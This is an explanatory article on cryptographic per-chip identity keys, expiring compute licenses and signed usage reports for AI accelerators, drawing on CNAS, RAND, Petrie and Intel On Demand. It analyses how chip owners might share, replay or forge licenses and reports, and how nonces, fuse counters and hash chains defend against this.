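# Per-chip identity keys for AI accelerators: stopping cloned and emulated chips from claiming compute licenses

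## Why a compute license must be tied to one particular chip

Compute licensing is a proposed way to control how much work an AI chip can do after its maker has sold it. The chips in question are AI accelerators, the processors such as Nvidia's H100 that data centers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. A chip built for the scheme counts its own work. When it reaches its allowance it stops, or slows to a crawl, until its owner supplies a new compute license: a short signed message that allows one chip a stated amount of further work. The party that signs licenses is the authorizer, which could be a regulator, the chip's manufacturer or several governments acting together. (An export license, which permits a sale abroad, is a different thing.)

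In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report proposes "operating licenses" that a security module on the chip would check and that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, another American research organization, proposed much the same thing that year under the name offline licensing. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip in the RAND version drops to 1% of its computing performance when its license runs out.

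Petrie (2024) then worked out a minimal design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware (the low-level software a chip loads when it starts). The design measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations, and the example license allows one chip 10<sup>15</sup> of them. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in a little under eight days. Owners whose machines have no internet connection could request a license by email and load it by hand.

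The proposals are aimed first at export control. A stolen chip would soon stop working, and a smuggler would have to keep filing false applications. CNAS also considers owners who refuse legally required verification, and possible international agreements on training large AI models. Such agreements would also need usage reports, which are statements signed by a chip of how much work it has done. Petrie suggests a more immediate use for these reports. A regulator could require proof that an owner has used up its old licenses before issuing more, so that nobody builds up a stockpile. Most of this is still only proposed. Ansari puts both on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing in the category "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

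### Four frauds

Licensing fails if the authorizer cannot be sure which chip a message concerns. Owners who want more work from their chips than they have permission for can exploit that uncertainty in four ways:

- They can use one license on many chips. An owner declares a single chip, receives a license for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles and loads it into a thousand chips, which then do a thousand times the permitted work.
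- They can use one license twice on the same chip. If the chip keeps no reliable record of the licenses it has already accepted, a single license lasts forever.
- They can forge a usage report or resend an old one. Resending takes no forgery at all, since a true report from an idle month will hide most of the work done in a busy one.
- They can have something else answer in the chip's place. A clone is a second device that holds a copy of a genuine chip's key, and an emulator is software or other hardware that answers as if it were a genuine accelerator. Neither has to be any good at AI work. It only has to produce the messages that the authorizer expects, for instance a report of light use for a chip whose meter the owner has disabled.

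Operators can also cheat by writing counterfeit licenses, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses. The authorizer's signature defends against this, so the defense depends on how well the authorizer guards its key, not on any secret in the chip. Owners may also attack the meter or the circuit that halts the chip, so a chip with a valid identity can still have a meter that falsely reads zero.

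### What a serial number can and cannot do

The obvious remedy is to give each chip its own device ID. In Petrie's design, every license contains a device ID, and a chip rejects any license that carries another chip's ID. If the owner cannot change the ID stored in the chip, this stops one license from working on a thousand genuine, unmodified chips.

The device ID is much less useful to the authorizer, who may be on another continent and sees only messages. Owners must quote the ID when they apply for a license, so they have to be able to read it, and anyone who has read it can type it into a message. With a spreadsheet of a thousand device IDs, a program can file reports for a thousand chips, whether or not those chips are still in the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially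 robust", meaning that they fail once somebody tries to defeat them.

What the chip needs is a secret that it can prove it has without giving the secret away.

### Keys, signatures and a small exchange

Public-key cryptography provides this. It works with pairs of numbers, a private key *sk* that the holder keeps secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may know. The holder of *sk* can compute a signature on a message *m*:

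*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" only if *s* was made with the matching private key and not a single bit of *m* has changed. Signing does not expose the private key. Each message needs a new signature, because a signature on one message is not valid for any other, whereas a serial number is the same in every message, so anyone who has seen it once can repeat it.

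Before signing, a device normally reduces the message to a hash, a fingerprint of fixed length (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 function). Finding two different messages with the same hash is infeasible. Hashes can also identify software. A chip can report the hash of the firmware it is running, and a verifier can compare it with the hash of the approved version.

A device identity key is a private signing key that only one chip holds. The authorizer still has to learn which public keys belong to real chips, because an owner can generate any number of key pairs on a laptop. A certificate authority solves this by signing a device certificate, which states that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Web browsers rely on the same arrangement. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on identifying AI agents, explains that a browser checks a site's identity through a chain of certificates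 that ends at a root authority it already trusts.

The example exchange below combines two elements of Petrie's design: a license request that contains random data and a status report signed with the chip's private key. It adds a random value from the authorizer.

1. The authorizer sends the chip a nonce, a random value that it will use only once.
2. The chip replies with an attestation. This is a signed statement of its device ID, the hash of its firmware, its usage so far and the authorizer's nonce. The chip includes a new nonce of its own and attaches its device certificate.
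3. The authorizer checks the certificate, uses the public key in it to check the signature, and checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent. It then signs a license that names this chip and repeats the chip's nonce.
4. The chip checks the authorizer's signature against a public key that the owner cannot replace. It checks that the license contains its own device ID and its own nonce, adds the allowance to its meter and deletes the nonce.

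An old attestation cannot be reused in step 2 because it contains an old nonce. The chance that two given random 128-bit nonces match is 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. A second copy of the license fails in step 4 because the chip no longer holds the matching nonce.

Even without an identity key, the chip's nonce would stop owners from reusing a license or sharing it between genuine chips. Petrie offers a version of this for chips that lack secure memory. But a nonce is a random number, so one from a smuggled chip looks the same as one from a declared chip. Without the signature in step 2, the authorizer would know that its license would work only once, but not on which chip.

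In some designs, the chip accepts licenses without a fresh exchange each time, so it must record which ones it has already used. Ordinary memory is unsuitable for this record because an owner can copy the contents, use a license, and then write the old contents back. A monotonic counter, which is a stored number that can only increase, prevents this. Chip makers already use such counters to stop a chip from going back to outdated firmware, and can build them from tiny on-chip fuses. The usage figure in step 2 needs similar protection, or the owner could reduce it before the chip signs it.

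Some writers on AI chips use "attestation" more narrowly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) defines it as the process by which a chip verifies its identity with a unique embedded key. The broader meaning, which also covers firmware and usage, matters for licensing because a genuine chip running altered firmware can report false meter readings.

### The owner as the adversary

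In the exchange above, the owner may carry every message between the chip and the authorizer. This is harmless in itself, because the owner can read, delay, copy or discard messages, but any alteration invalidates a signature. The weak point is the private key, which is inside a chip that the owner has bought, keeps in its own building and can take apart.

Most chip security does not have to guard against the chip's owner. CNAS gives the examples of iPhone security hardware, which keeps unauthorized applications off the phone, and similar features that Google uses to check that the chips in its own data centers have not been compromised. Google owns those chips and wants the check to work. The closest familiar parallel to licensing, which CNAS also mentions, is the security chip in a gaming PC that helps prevent cheating, because the suspected cheater is the PC's owner. O'Gara and colleagues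 likewise note that chip security developed largely to protect users' privacy and confidentiality, whereas a chip that monitors compliance has to account for the possibility that its user is the attacker.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) finds that current trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that run code isolated from the rest of the machine, are not secure against physical attacks. Their designers assume that people with physical access will not attack. CNAS likewise warns that commercial versions of the technology typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. An owner with ten thousand chips can also afford to ruin a few dozen while learning how to open one.

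CNAS uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. The strength of protection needed depends on how much an adversary will spend and how much it fears being caught, so Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will commit substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who knows. A cloud company with a reputation to lose might belong to the first group, a state cheating on a treaty it has signed to the second, and a state that has seized a shipment of chips to the third.

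Different settings call for different defenses. CNAS proposes starting with firmware, then moving to tamper-evident chips, which permanently show any tampering, and eventually to chips that resist it. Tamper evidence deters owners who fear exposure, provided someone inspects the chips, but it does not deter owners who don't care about being caught. Ansari argues that tamper evidence backed by inspection, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, is the right standard for governance hardware. That seems reasonable for most on-chip mechanisms, but identity keys are a harder case because a key that an owner has copied out of a chip keeps producing valid signatures until an inspector examines the chip and someone acts on the result.

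### Chip identity among the proposed mechanisms

Scher and Thiergart reviewed the mechanisms that two governments might use to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart list "chip identity verification" as a building block that enables other chip mechanisms, with the identifier perhaps secured as a private key or by a physically unclonable function (a circuit that derives a secret from random manufacturing variation). They rate its feasibility as high, with one to three years to design and implement it. Some of their other ratings give a sense of scale:

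| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | under 1 year |
| Chip identity verification | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Location tracking by response time | High | 2–4 years |
| Secure cryptographic operations on the chip | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Operating licenses through firmware, on current chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
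| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" means that some innovation is needed, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The estimates assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

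The "high" rating for chip identity is hard to reconcile with the "medium" for secure signing on the chip, because a chip proves its identity by signing. According to the notes on both, many AI chips can already do something of the kind, but their robustness against an adversary is unclear. So the "high" probably reflects how easily manufacturers can give every chip an identity more than how well the chip would protect that identity from a determined owner. Ansari's account of the H100 supports this reading. The chip already has keys fused in at manufacture and can produce attestations, but there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between that commercial system and one that could withstand a state with physical access.

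Other proposals have the same weakness. To verify a chip's location, trusted servers send it challenges and time its signed answers, a technique that could satisfy the Chip Security Act now before the US Congress. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read the chip's private key can load it onto a second chip, which can then answer from wherever the authorities expect the first to be. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) relies on the same signals to expose large-scale evasion, on the grounds that the authorities would notice if many chips stopped answering at once. They would not notice if emulators with valid keys kept answering for the missing chips.

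Per-chip keys matter less where inspectors can enter the building. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that works with existing AI hardware and relies on guards, access controls and wiring inspections, without deep inspection of the silicon. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready, though their inspectors would still use unique chip identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present. Licensing for exported chips has to work in places that no inspector visits, where the authorizer has little evidence beyond what the chip signs.

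## Binding each license to one chip and one use

To stop owners from sharing and reusing licenses, a chip must recognize a license meant for another chip and a license it has already used. Petrie (2024) describes a design that might let existing AI chips do both.

The design depends on permission that expires. Sending an order to stop would be useless, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and would block the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three co-authors, argues that expiring permission is therefore the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

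### The license and the checks at startup

A license in the 2024 design is a small file with four fields:

- a device ID *d*, for the chip that may use the license
- a license ID *n*, a number that rises with each new license
- an allowance *c*, in clock cycles (10<sup>15</sup> in Petrie's example)
- a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, (*d*, *n*, *c*)), made with the authorizer's private key *sk*

The signature covers the other three fields together, so an owner cannot alter any of them.

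When the chip starts, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and that the firmware's version number is not below a minimum stored in the chip.
2. It looks in its storage for a license. Several can wait there, so that work need not stop whenever one runs out.
3. It checks that *d* is its own device ID, that *n* is higher than the ID of any license it has used before, that *c* is a reasonable number (not negative, for instance), and that *s* is valid under the authorizer's public key.
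4. If no license passes, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
5. If a license passes, the chip records *n* as used and adds *c* to its meter.
6. Each clock cycle lowers the meter by one. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Only the authorizer can write a valid *c*, so the check on the allowance mainly guards against the authorizer's own mistakes. The chip must also check that *n* is greater than the last license ID used. In their summary of the design, O'Gara and colleagues say the chip rejects any ID lower than the last one used. Taken literally, that rule would let an owner reuse the latest license indefinitely, because its ID equals the last one used.

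Step 1 matters because the authorizer's public key is part of the firmware. Owners who could load their own firmware could replace that key with one whose private half they hold, or leave out the checks. They might also go back to an old version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. The stored minimum prevents this, provided that someone raised it when installing the new firmware, and Petrie proposes that chips then attest that it was raised. But if a released version turns out to have a flaw, any chip whose stored minimum still permits that version can keep running it indefinitely.

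Petrie measures work in clock cycles because they closely track time in use and every AI chip can already count them. A commenter on the forum post *one implementation of regulatory gpu restrictions* suggested much the same license file, but with a duration instead of a number of cycles. The chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot slow down or set back. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such a clock could also make licenses expire on a set date, which would make stockpiling them pointless.

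### Recording used licenses

The check on *n* works only if the chip keeps a reliable record of the highest license ID it has used. Ordinary flash memory, the rewritable storage in memory sticks, fails because an owner can restore an old copy of the record. If the record reads 40, the owner can copy it, run the chip for a week on license 41, and write the copy back. The chip will then accept license 41 again.

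Having the chip sign the record would stop an owner from changing the number in it, but not from restoring an old record. The chip signed the old record too, so that signature is still valid, and it does not show whether a later record exists.

Petrie proposes a monotonic counter made of fuses, tiny links that a pulse of current permanently changes. Fuses cannot count in ordinary binary, because going from 1 (written 01) to 2 (written 10) means turning one bit back to 0, which a fuse cannot do. The chip instead burns one fuse per step, a method that O'Gara and colleagues call unary counting. They consider it practical only for numbers that rise slowly and stay small, such as license activations.

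With 40 fuses burned, the chip accepts license 41 and burns the next fuse. An owner who managed to burn extra fuses would only invalidate licenses the chip could otherwise have used. The authorizer has to number licenses separately for each chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a single sequence for each chip operator, but if an operator had a thousand chips, the license IDs for any one chip would jump by about a thousand each week, and its fuse counter would run out almost at once.

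Even with careful numbering, fuses are scarce. According to Nvidia's product brief, the H100 PCIe card has a boost clock of 1,755 MHz. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example license lasts just under a week:

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A chip that runs without a break for five years, or 1,826 days, would need roughly 270 licenses and therefore 270 fuses. Petrie guesses that existing chips have "maybe 10s or 100s" of unused bits, and public documents on the H100 do not reveal how many it has. Petrie suggests larger allowances as a way around the shortage. For five years of continuous running at 1.7 GHz, the figures are as follows:

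| Spare fuses | Allowance per license (cycles) | Running time per license |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 6 months |
| 50 | 5.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 18 days |
| 270 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 week |

Longer licenses make a chip slower to shut off. If the authorizer decides to stop a chip that has ten spare fuses, the owner may still have six months of permitted work left.

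Restarts also use up fuses. In the 2024 design, a chip loses the rest of its license when the power goes off, and it needs a new license, which uses another fuse, to start again. A chip with 100 spare fuses could therefore start at most 100 times in its life, and one with only ten would be very impractical.

Keeping the balance through a power cut would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot. O'Gara and colleagues sketch a few ways to build it. The chip could keep the running count in fast memory and save it to flash once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last save when the supply fails. Without the capacitor, an honest owner would lose at most an hour's allowance per power cut, about 0.6% of the example license. The flash would still need protection against the trick with license 41. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a sealed enclosure with a filtered power supply,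 which Petrie's firmware update could not add to chips already sold.

### Asking for permission at every start

In Petrie's alternative, a chip without spare secure memory sends the authorizer a new nonce each time it starts and accepts only a license that contains that nonce. The chip does not have to retain anything through a power cut, because an old license does not match the new nonce.

Copy protection for video already works this way. PlayReady, Microsoft's system for controlling who may play a film, puts a random number into every license request. If the player keeps a license only in working memory, it rejects that license unless it contains the same number. Microsoft's *License Nonce* explains that without this check, an attacker could replay one such license to play the film indefinitely.

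Nonces have their own drawbacks. With numbered licenses, the authorizer can sign ten in advance and the owner can load them as needed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which builds on Petrie's proposal, describes delivery on physical media as one option, which suits numbered licenses well. With nonces, an owner whose data center has no internet connection must carry nonces out before carrying licenses in, and must do so after every restart. The random number generator also becomes a target, since an owner who could make it repeat an old nonce could reuse the matching license.

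### Ten thousand locks on one chip

In the firmware design, a single set of checks guards the whole chip, so an attacker has to defeat it only once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called "security blocks", across the chip, each of which checks for permission independently. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as sending a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A block without permission stops performing its operation, which makes the results of the whole computation faulty.

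The meter in each block starts at zero when the power comes on, and only a license for the block's own 128-bit nonce raises it. Every operation lowers it, and the block stops when the meter reaches zero. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them. Petrie's main concern is a secret project to unlock more than 10,000 chips, with a budget of perhaps a billion dollars. Defending against a state that attacks openly and may have helped make the chips is a more ambitious goal.

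The blocks take up little room. Most of each block is the circuit for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so ten thousand blocks would contain 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The nonces are long enough that no chip will ever stumble on an old one. Petrie estimates how many licenses the authorizer might have signed after five years, assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block per day:

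10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>

The paper prints 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error makes no practical difference, because the chance that a new nonce matches one already signed is about 10<sup>−26</sup> with the corrected total and 10<sup>−25</sup> with the printed one. Even if owners restarted a million chips of 10,000 blocks every second for five years, the chance of any match would be less than one in a million, as long as the nonces are truly random. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block to make the nonces harder to bias.

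The traffic is more of a problem. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kB per renewal. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kB would cover only some 600 blocks. A network could easily carry either amount, but owners of isolated data centers may object to sending out thousands of random-looking numbers that could conceal stolen data. The authorizer would also have to sign about 230,000 nonces a second if it served a million chips with 10,000 blocks each and two renewals a day.

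Ansari compares the blocks with the main alternative, a single "guarantee processor" that sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. An enclosure is easier to harden but is a single point of failure. The blocks provide redundancy, but they lie exposed across the chip's surface with no common boundary to protect them. Engineers could not build either design today, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that the same is true of most enforcement mechanisms.

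### Variants that rest on different assumptions

A flaw in the random number generator or the signature algorithm would affect every block of the same design. Petrie therefore suggests mixing in blocks of other kinds.

In one variant, the block forms its nonce from a unique block ID and a count of the licenses it has used, instead of a random number. It stores the count in antifuses (links that start open and close permanently). Five years of daily licenses need about 2,000 antifuses per block. Existing chips are short of spare bits, but a chip designed for this purpose would have enough. Programming an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable that supply. The block should therefore confirm that the count has gone up before it adds the allowance.

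Another variant replaces public-key signatures, which a large quantum computer might one day break, with symmetric cryptography, which uses the same key to create and check a license. The authorizer and the block share a 256-bit key, which the authorizer uses to produce a license for the block's nonce. Because the block stores this key, an attacker who extracts it can forge licenses. Petrie therefore wants each block to have a different secret, so that an attacker who extracts one can't use it to license other blocks.

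The last variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer. The nonce picks out 50 of them, and a license is valid if it contains those 50 bits. Every license reveals some of the secret, so Petrie makes these licenses monthly and allows for about 100 in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. By then an owner would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and would have to guess the other 25. Petrie calculates that trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations at one guess a second would take about a year.

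That estimate is too generous, because the owner can keep trying new requests until one succeeds. The owner knows any one of the 50 bits with probability ½ and guesses an unknown bit correctly half the time, so the chance of getting each bit right is ¾. The chance of getting all 50 right is (¾)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. If every attempt uses a new nonce and takes two seconds, success takes about six weeks on average. This is easy to fix by using more secret bits. With 20,000, the owner would know only a quarter of them after five years, and success would then take about a thousand years on average.

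The variants differ most in what an owner can gain by opening the chip and reading a block's contents:

| Type of block | What it stores permanently | What an owner gains by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Public key and random nonce | The authorizer's public key | Nothing |
| Public key and antifuse counter | The public key, a block ID and a count | Nothing |
| Symmetric key | A 256-bit secret key | The ability to write licenses for that block |
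| Pre-shared bits | 10,000 secret bits | The ability to write licenses for that block |

### Checking a license and proving identity

A chip that checks licenses with a public key needs no secret. The authorizer holds the private key and the chip only runs Verify, so an owner who read every bit in the chip still could not forge a license. Petrie counts this among the strengths of the main block design, which builds the public key into the circuit, where nobody can change it after manufacture. Both this key and the device ID in the 2024 design need protection against replacement, but not against reading.

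When a chip requests a license from the regulator, it has to prove which chip it is, which requires a secret of its own. Neither the boot-time request in the 2024 design nor the main block design of 2025 includes such a proof. Petrie writes that the regulator could sign requests from "pre-authorized chips" immediately, but an unsigned nonce does not show which chip sent it.

Suppose a company has declared 1,000 chips, secretly owns 300 more, and requests weekly licenses by sending in nonces. If the authorizer signs every nonce it receives, all 1,300 chips run. A limit of 1,000 licenses a week would leave no allowance for restarts, each of which requires a new nonce and a new license. If the authorizer allows 10% extra for restarts, the company can use the extra licenses to keep 100 smuggled chips running all week, because the authorizer cannot distinguish a restarted chip from a different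 chip.

Even a strict limit controls only the total amount of work, not which chips do it. The company could sell 300 of its declared chips to a buyer barred from having them, keep requesting 1,000 licenses a week, and forward 300 of them to the buyer. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that a regulator who finds chips missing during an inspection should stop issuing licenses for them. The regulator cannot do that if nonces are anonymous, because it does not know which requests to refuse. The company could also submit random numbers from a laptop in place of chip nonces. The resulting licenses would not work on any chip, but the authorizer would still believe that 1,000 chips were in use.

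Part of the problem can be solved without a secret. If each license contains a device ID as well as the nonce, and owners cannot change the IDs in their chips, a license for chip 12 works only on chip 12, no matter who requested it. The authorizer can refuse licenses for IDs on a list of stolen chips, and an undeclared chip gets no license.

The authorizer then knows which chip a license will work on, but it still does not know who sent the request, because a device ID alone does not prove the sender's identity. It also cannot trust a claim that chip 12 has used up its last license.

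According to Microsoft's *Licenses Restricted by Binding Policy*, a PlayReady player sends a certificate with every license request, and the server encrypts the license to the public key in that certificate so that only that player can use it. Microsoft's *DRM Version 7 Server Message Processing Events and Sequencing Rules* requires the server to refuse a request if the player's certificate is not on the list of accepted ones or the player's signature is invalid. A film license has to be encrypted because anyone who can read it can unlock the film, but a compute license could be made public without harm, so the authorizer could require signed requests without encrypting the licenses.

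On a chip with 10,000 security blocks, one device identity key could sign the whole batch of nonces, so the blocks themselves would not need to hold secrets. But the signing circuit would have to collect the nonces directly from the blocks. Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, and if the owner could add nonces from a smuggled chip to the batch, the signature would cover those too.

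Keeping the blocks free of secrets also limits what they can do. Petrie suggests that future versions could attest to the computations they have controlled, building a tamper-resistant log of the chip's activity. Each block would then need a signing key, which would give owners a reason to read its contents.

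## Signing usage reports so that they cannot be forged or replayed

A usage report goes from the chip to the authorizer, so this time the chip has to sign it and needs a private key to do so. The authorizer also has to distinguish current reports from old ones and notice when a report is missing.

### Building the report field by field

The simplest report would be just the work counter *w*, the total number of clock cycles the chip has run since manufacture. Without it, the owner could claim any amount of use. But a laptop could also produce that number, so the chip adds a signature *s* made with its device identity key.

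The work counter is separate from the license meter, which counts down, and it should never reset. If it reset after each report, an owner could withhold the report for a busy week and that week's work would never appear. With a lifetime total, the next report includes that work. The counter also has to be large. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a 4-byte counter would overflow after 2.5 seconds, while an 8-byte counter would last more than 340 years.

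The next field is the device ID *d*. Suppose an owner has one idle chip and 999 busy ones. The idle chip's signature and certificate are genuine, so if the authorizer checks nothing else, the idle chip can sign reports for all the others. The authorizer should check that the ID in the report belongs to the chip it asked about and matches the ID in the device certificate. Since the certificate already links the key to an ID, this field is partly a safeguard against careless checking.

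The running-time counter *t* records how many seconds the chip has had power since manufacture. It lets the authorizer distinguish a chip that was switched off from one whose owner has stalled the work counter, which would appear to have had power all week and done almost no work. Some chips really do sit idle, so this pattern justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove fraud. A chip also cannot credibly report more work than its running time allows, because an H100 cannot run more than 1.755 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles per second.

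If the report omits the firmware measurement *f* (the hash of the chip's firmware), an owner who has loaded altered firmware can halve the count before the chip signs it. The code that computes the hash has to run before the firmware and be protected from it. Otherwise, the altered firmware could supply the hash of the approved version.

The nonce *r* from the verifier (whoever checks the report, here the authorizer) stops an owner from resending last week's report or having the chip sign reports in advance. Without it, an owner could have a new chip sign fifty reports in its first hour, each with slightly higher counters than the one before, and then send in one a week for a year while the chip runs at full speed. The reports would all be genuine and in the right order, but they wouldn't show the chip's current usage.

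The last field, *h*, is a hash of the previous report. It exposes missing reports and some attempts to turn the counters back. The *k*th report and its signature are then:

*R<sub>k</sub>* = (*d*, *w<sub>k</sub>*, *t<sub>k</sub>*, *f<sub>k</sub>*, *r<sub>k</sub>*, *h<sub>k</sub>*)

*s<sub>k</sub>* = Sign(*sk*, *R<sub>k</sub>*)

*h*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = Hash(*R<sub>k</sub>*, *s<sub>k</sub>*)

The chip has to sign all six fields together. If it signed each one separately, an owner could combine this week's nonce with last month's work counter.

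### Two sample reports

Here are two invented reports from one chip, a week apart. The table shows only the first four characters of each hash and nonce.

| Field | 1 June | 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | 12 | 12 |
| Work counter (cycles) | 4.00 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.95 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Running time (seconds) | 2,600,000 | 3,190,000 |
| Firmware measurement | a9d4… | a9d4… |
| Nonce | 7f3a… | c418… |
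| Hash of previous report | 91c0… | 5be2… |
| Signature | valid | valid |

The hash of the 1 June report is 5be2…, so the 8 June report follows it directly. Between the two, the chip ran 9.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles in 590,000 seconds, or about 1.61 billion a second, a rate an H100 can reach. The running time is also possible, because a week has 604,800 seconds.

On 8 June, the owner resends the 1 June report to hide the week's work. The authorizer has just sent the nonce c418…, but the report contains 7f3a…, so the authorizer can tell the report is old. If the owner edits the nonce, the signature is no longer valid.

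**Reports in the wrong order.** The owner delivers both reports on one disk but swaps them, hoping the authorizer will keep the last total it reads, 4.00 × 10<sup>15</sup>. A report that followed the 8 June one would contain that report's hash, d07e…. The 1 June report contains 91c0… instead, and its counters are lower than those in the 8 June report.

An owner who can copy and restore the memory that holds a chip's counters can turn them back. Suppose that after the 8 June report, the owner restores a copy made just after the 1 June report and runs the chip for another 745,000 seconds. On 17 June the chip answers a new nonce with a work counter of 5.20 × 10<sup>15</sup> and a running time of 3,345,000 seconds. Both are higher than on 8 June, so the chip seems to have been off for most of the nine days and to have run 0.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, when it has really run 1.20 × 10<sup>15</sup>.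 The nonce and the signature are correct. The authorizer can detect the fraud only from the hash, because the restored memory still holds 5be2… instead of the expected d07e….

A more careful owner would restore a copy made just after the 8 June report, because that copy holds the right hash. The chip therefore still needs memory that the owner cannot restore to an earlier state. If the chip burns a fuse for every license it uses, it can report the number of burned fuses, which the owner cannot reduce. A chip that has used twelve licenses for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles each but reports only 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles of work would attract attention, although frequent restarts could explain the difference.

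A hash that doesn't match may also have an innocent cause, such as a lost email. The authorizer can then ask for the missing report, which the owner cannot fake. The chip should store each report's hash before sending the report. Otherwise, a power cut between the two steps could make an honest owner appear to be cheating. Two devices reporting under one identity would also break the sequence.

The hashes also help data centers with no internet connection. A chip could sign a report every day but include a nonce only in the last report of the month. Because each report contains the hash of the one before, the owner could not remove or alter a daily report without breaking the sequence.

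### Intel On Demand

Intel has already put several of these parts into ordinary server processors. It announced the system in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon, according to TechSpot, and later renamed it Intel On Demand. Intel offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. Customers could pay once to switch on features already in the chip, such as circuits that speed up encryption and data transfer, or pay by use, which required a meter.

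Each processor has a Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), an 8-byte device ID that software on the server can read, despite the word "protected". Lenovo's *Enabling features* tells customers who bought a feature for a Lenovo server to type the PPIN into a website, which generates an activation key for that processor. The customer does not have to prove that the number is right. This hardly matters in a sale, since customers who enter the wrong number get a key they cannot use.

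The Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes what happens on the server:

1. Software writes an authentication key certificate into the processor's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The processor uses this certificate to check licenses.
2. Software writes a capability activation payload, the file that switches on a feature.
3. The processor checks the payload against the certificate and, if the payload is valid, changes its own configuration.
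4. The customer turns the server off and on again to finish activating the feature.

Intel (2022) also documents the license record that the processor stores. The record contains the license type (one-time or metered), a 64-bit license ID, the PPIN and a list of features. It is much like Petrie's compute license, except that it lists features instead of a number of cycles. Intel allowed for the possibility of moving a license to another processor, and the source code of its command-line tool, *intel_sdsi.c*, has a field for the previous PPIN. A compute license could move safely only if the old chip first proved that it had given the license up.

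Unlike fuses, Intel's storage can be rewritten, but it wears out, and the processor gives warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of the update limit. The processor also limits failed activation attempts between restarts.

### The meter and its signature

Intel's usage record, called a meter certificate, contains the PPIN, a counter for each metered feature, and a master reference counter that measures how long the processor has had power. The master counter only goes up. It is 4 bytes long and by default counts in units of 1,000 milliseconds, so it wraps around to zero after 2<sup>32</sup> seconds, or about 136 years. The record also includes the unit. If the unit were one millisecond, the counter would wrap in less than 50 days.

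Despite its name, the meter certificate does not carry a cryptographic signature. Its "signature" field contains only the letters MTDB, which identify the type of record, so anyone could write a convincing one in a text editor. The real signature comes from a separate exchange that uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one piece of hardware check the identity and state of another. Nvidia's AI chips use it too. The party asking the questions is the requester, and the exchange with an Intel processor goes as follows:

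1. The requester and the processor agree on a protocol version and on algorithms. Intel's documentation lists SHA-384 for hashes and ECDSA P-384, a widely used signature algorithm, for signatures.
2. The requester fetches the processor's certificate chain, or only a hash of it if it already has the chain.
3. The requester sends a challenge with a nonce, and the processor signs its answer.
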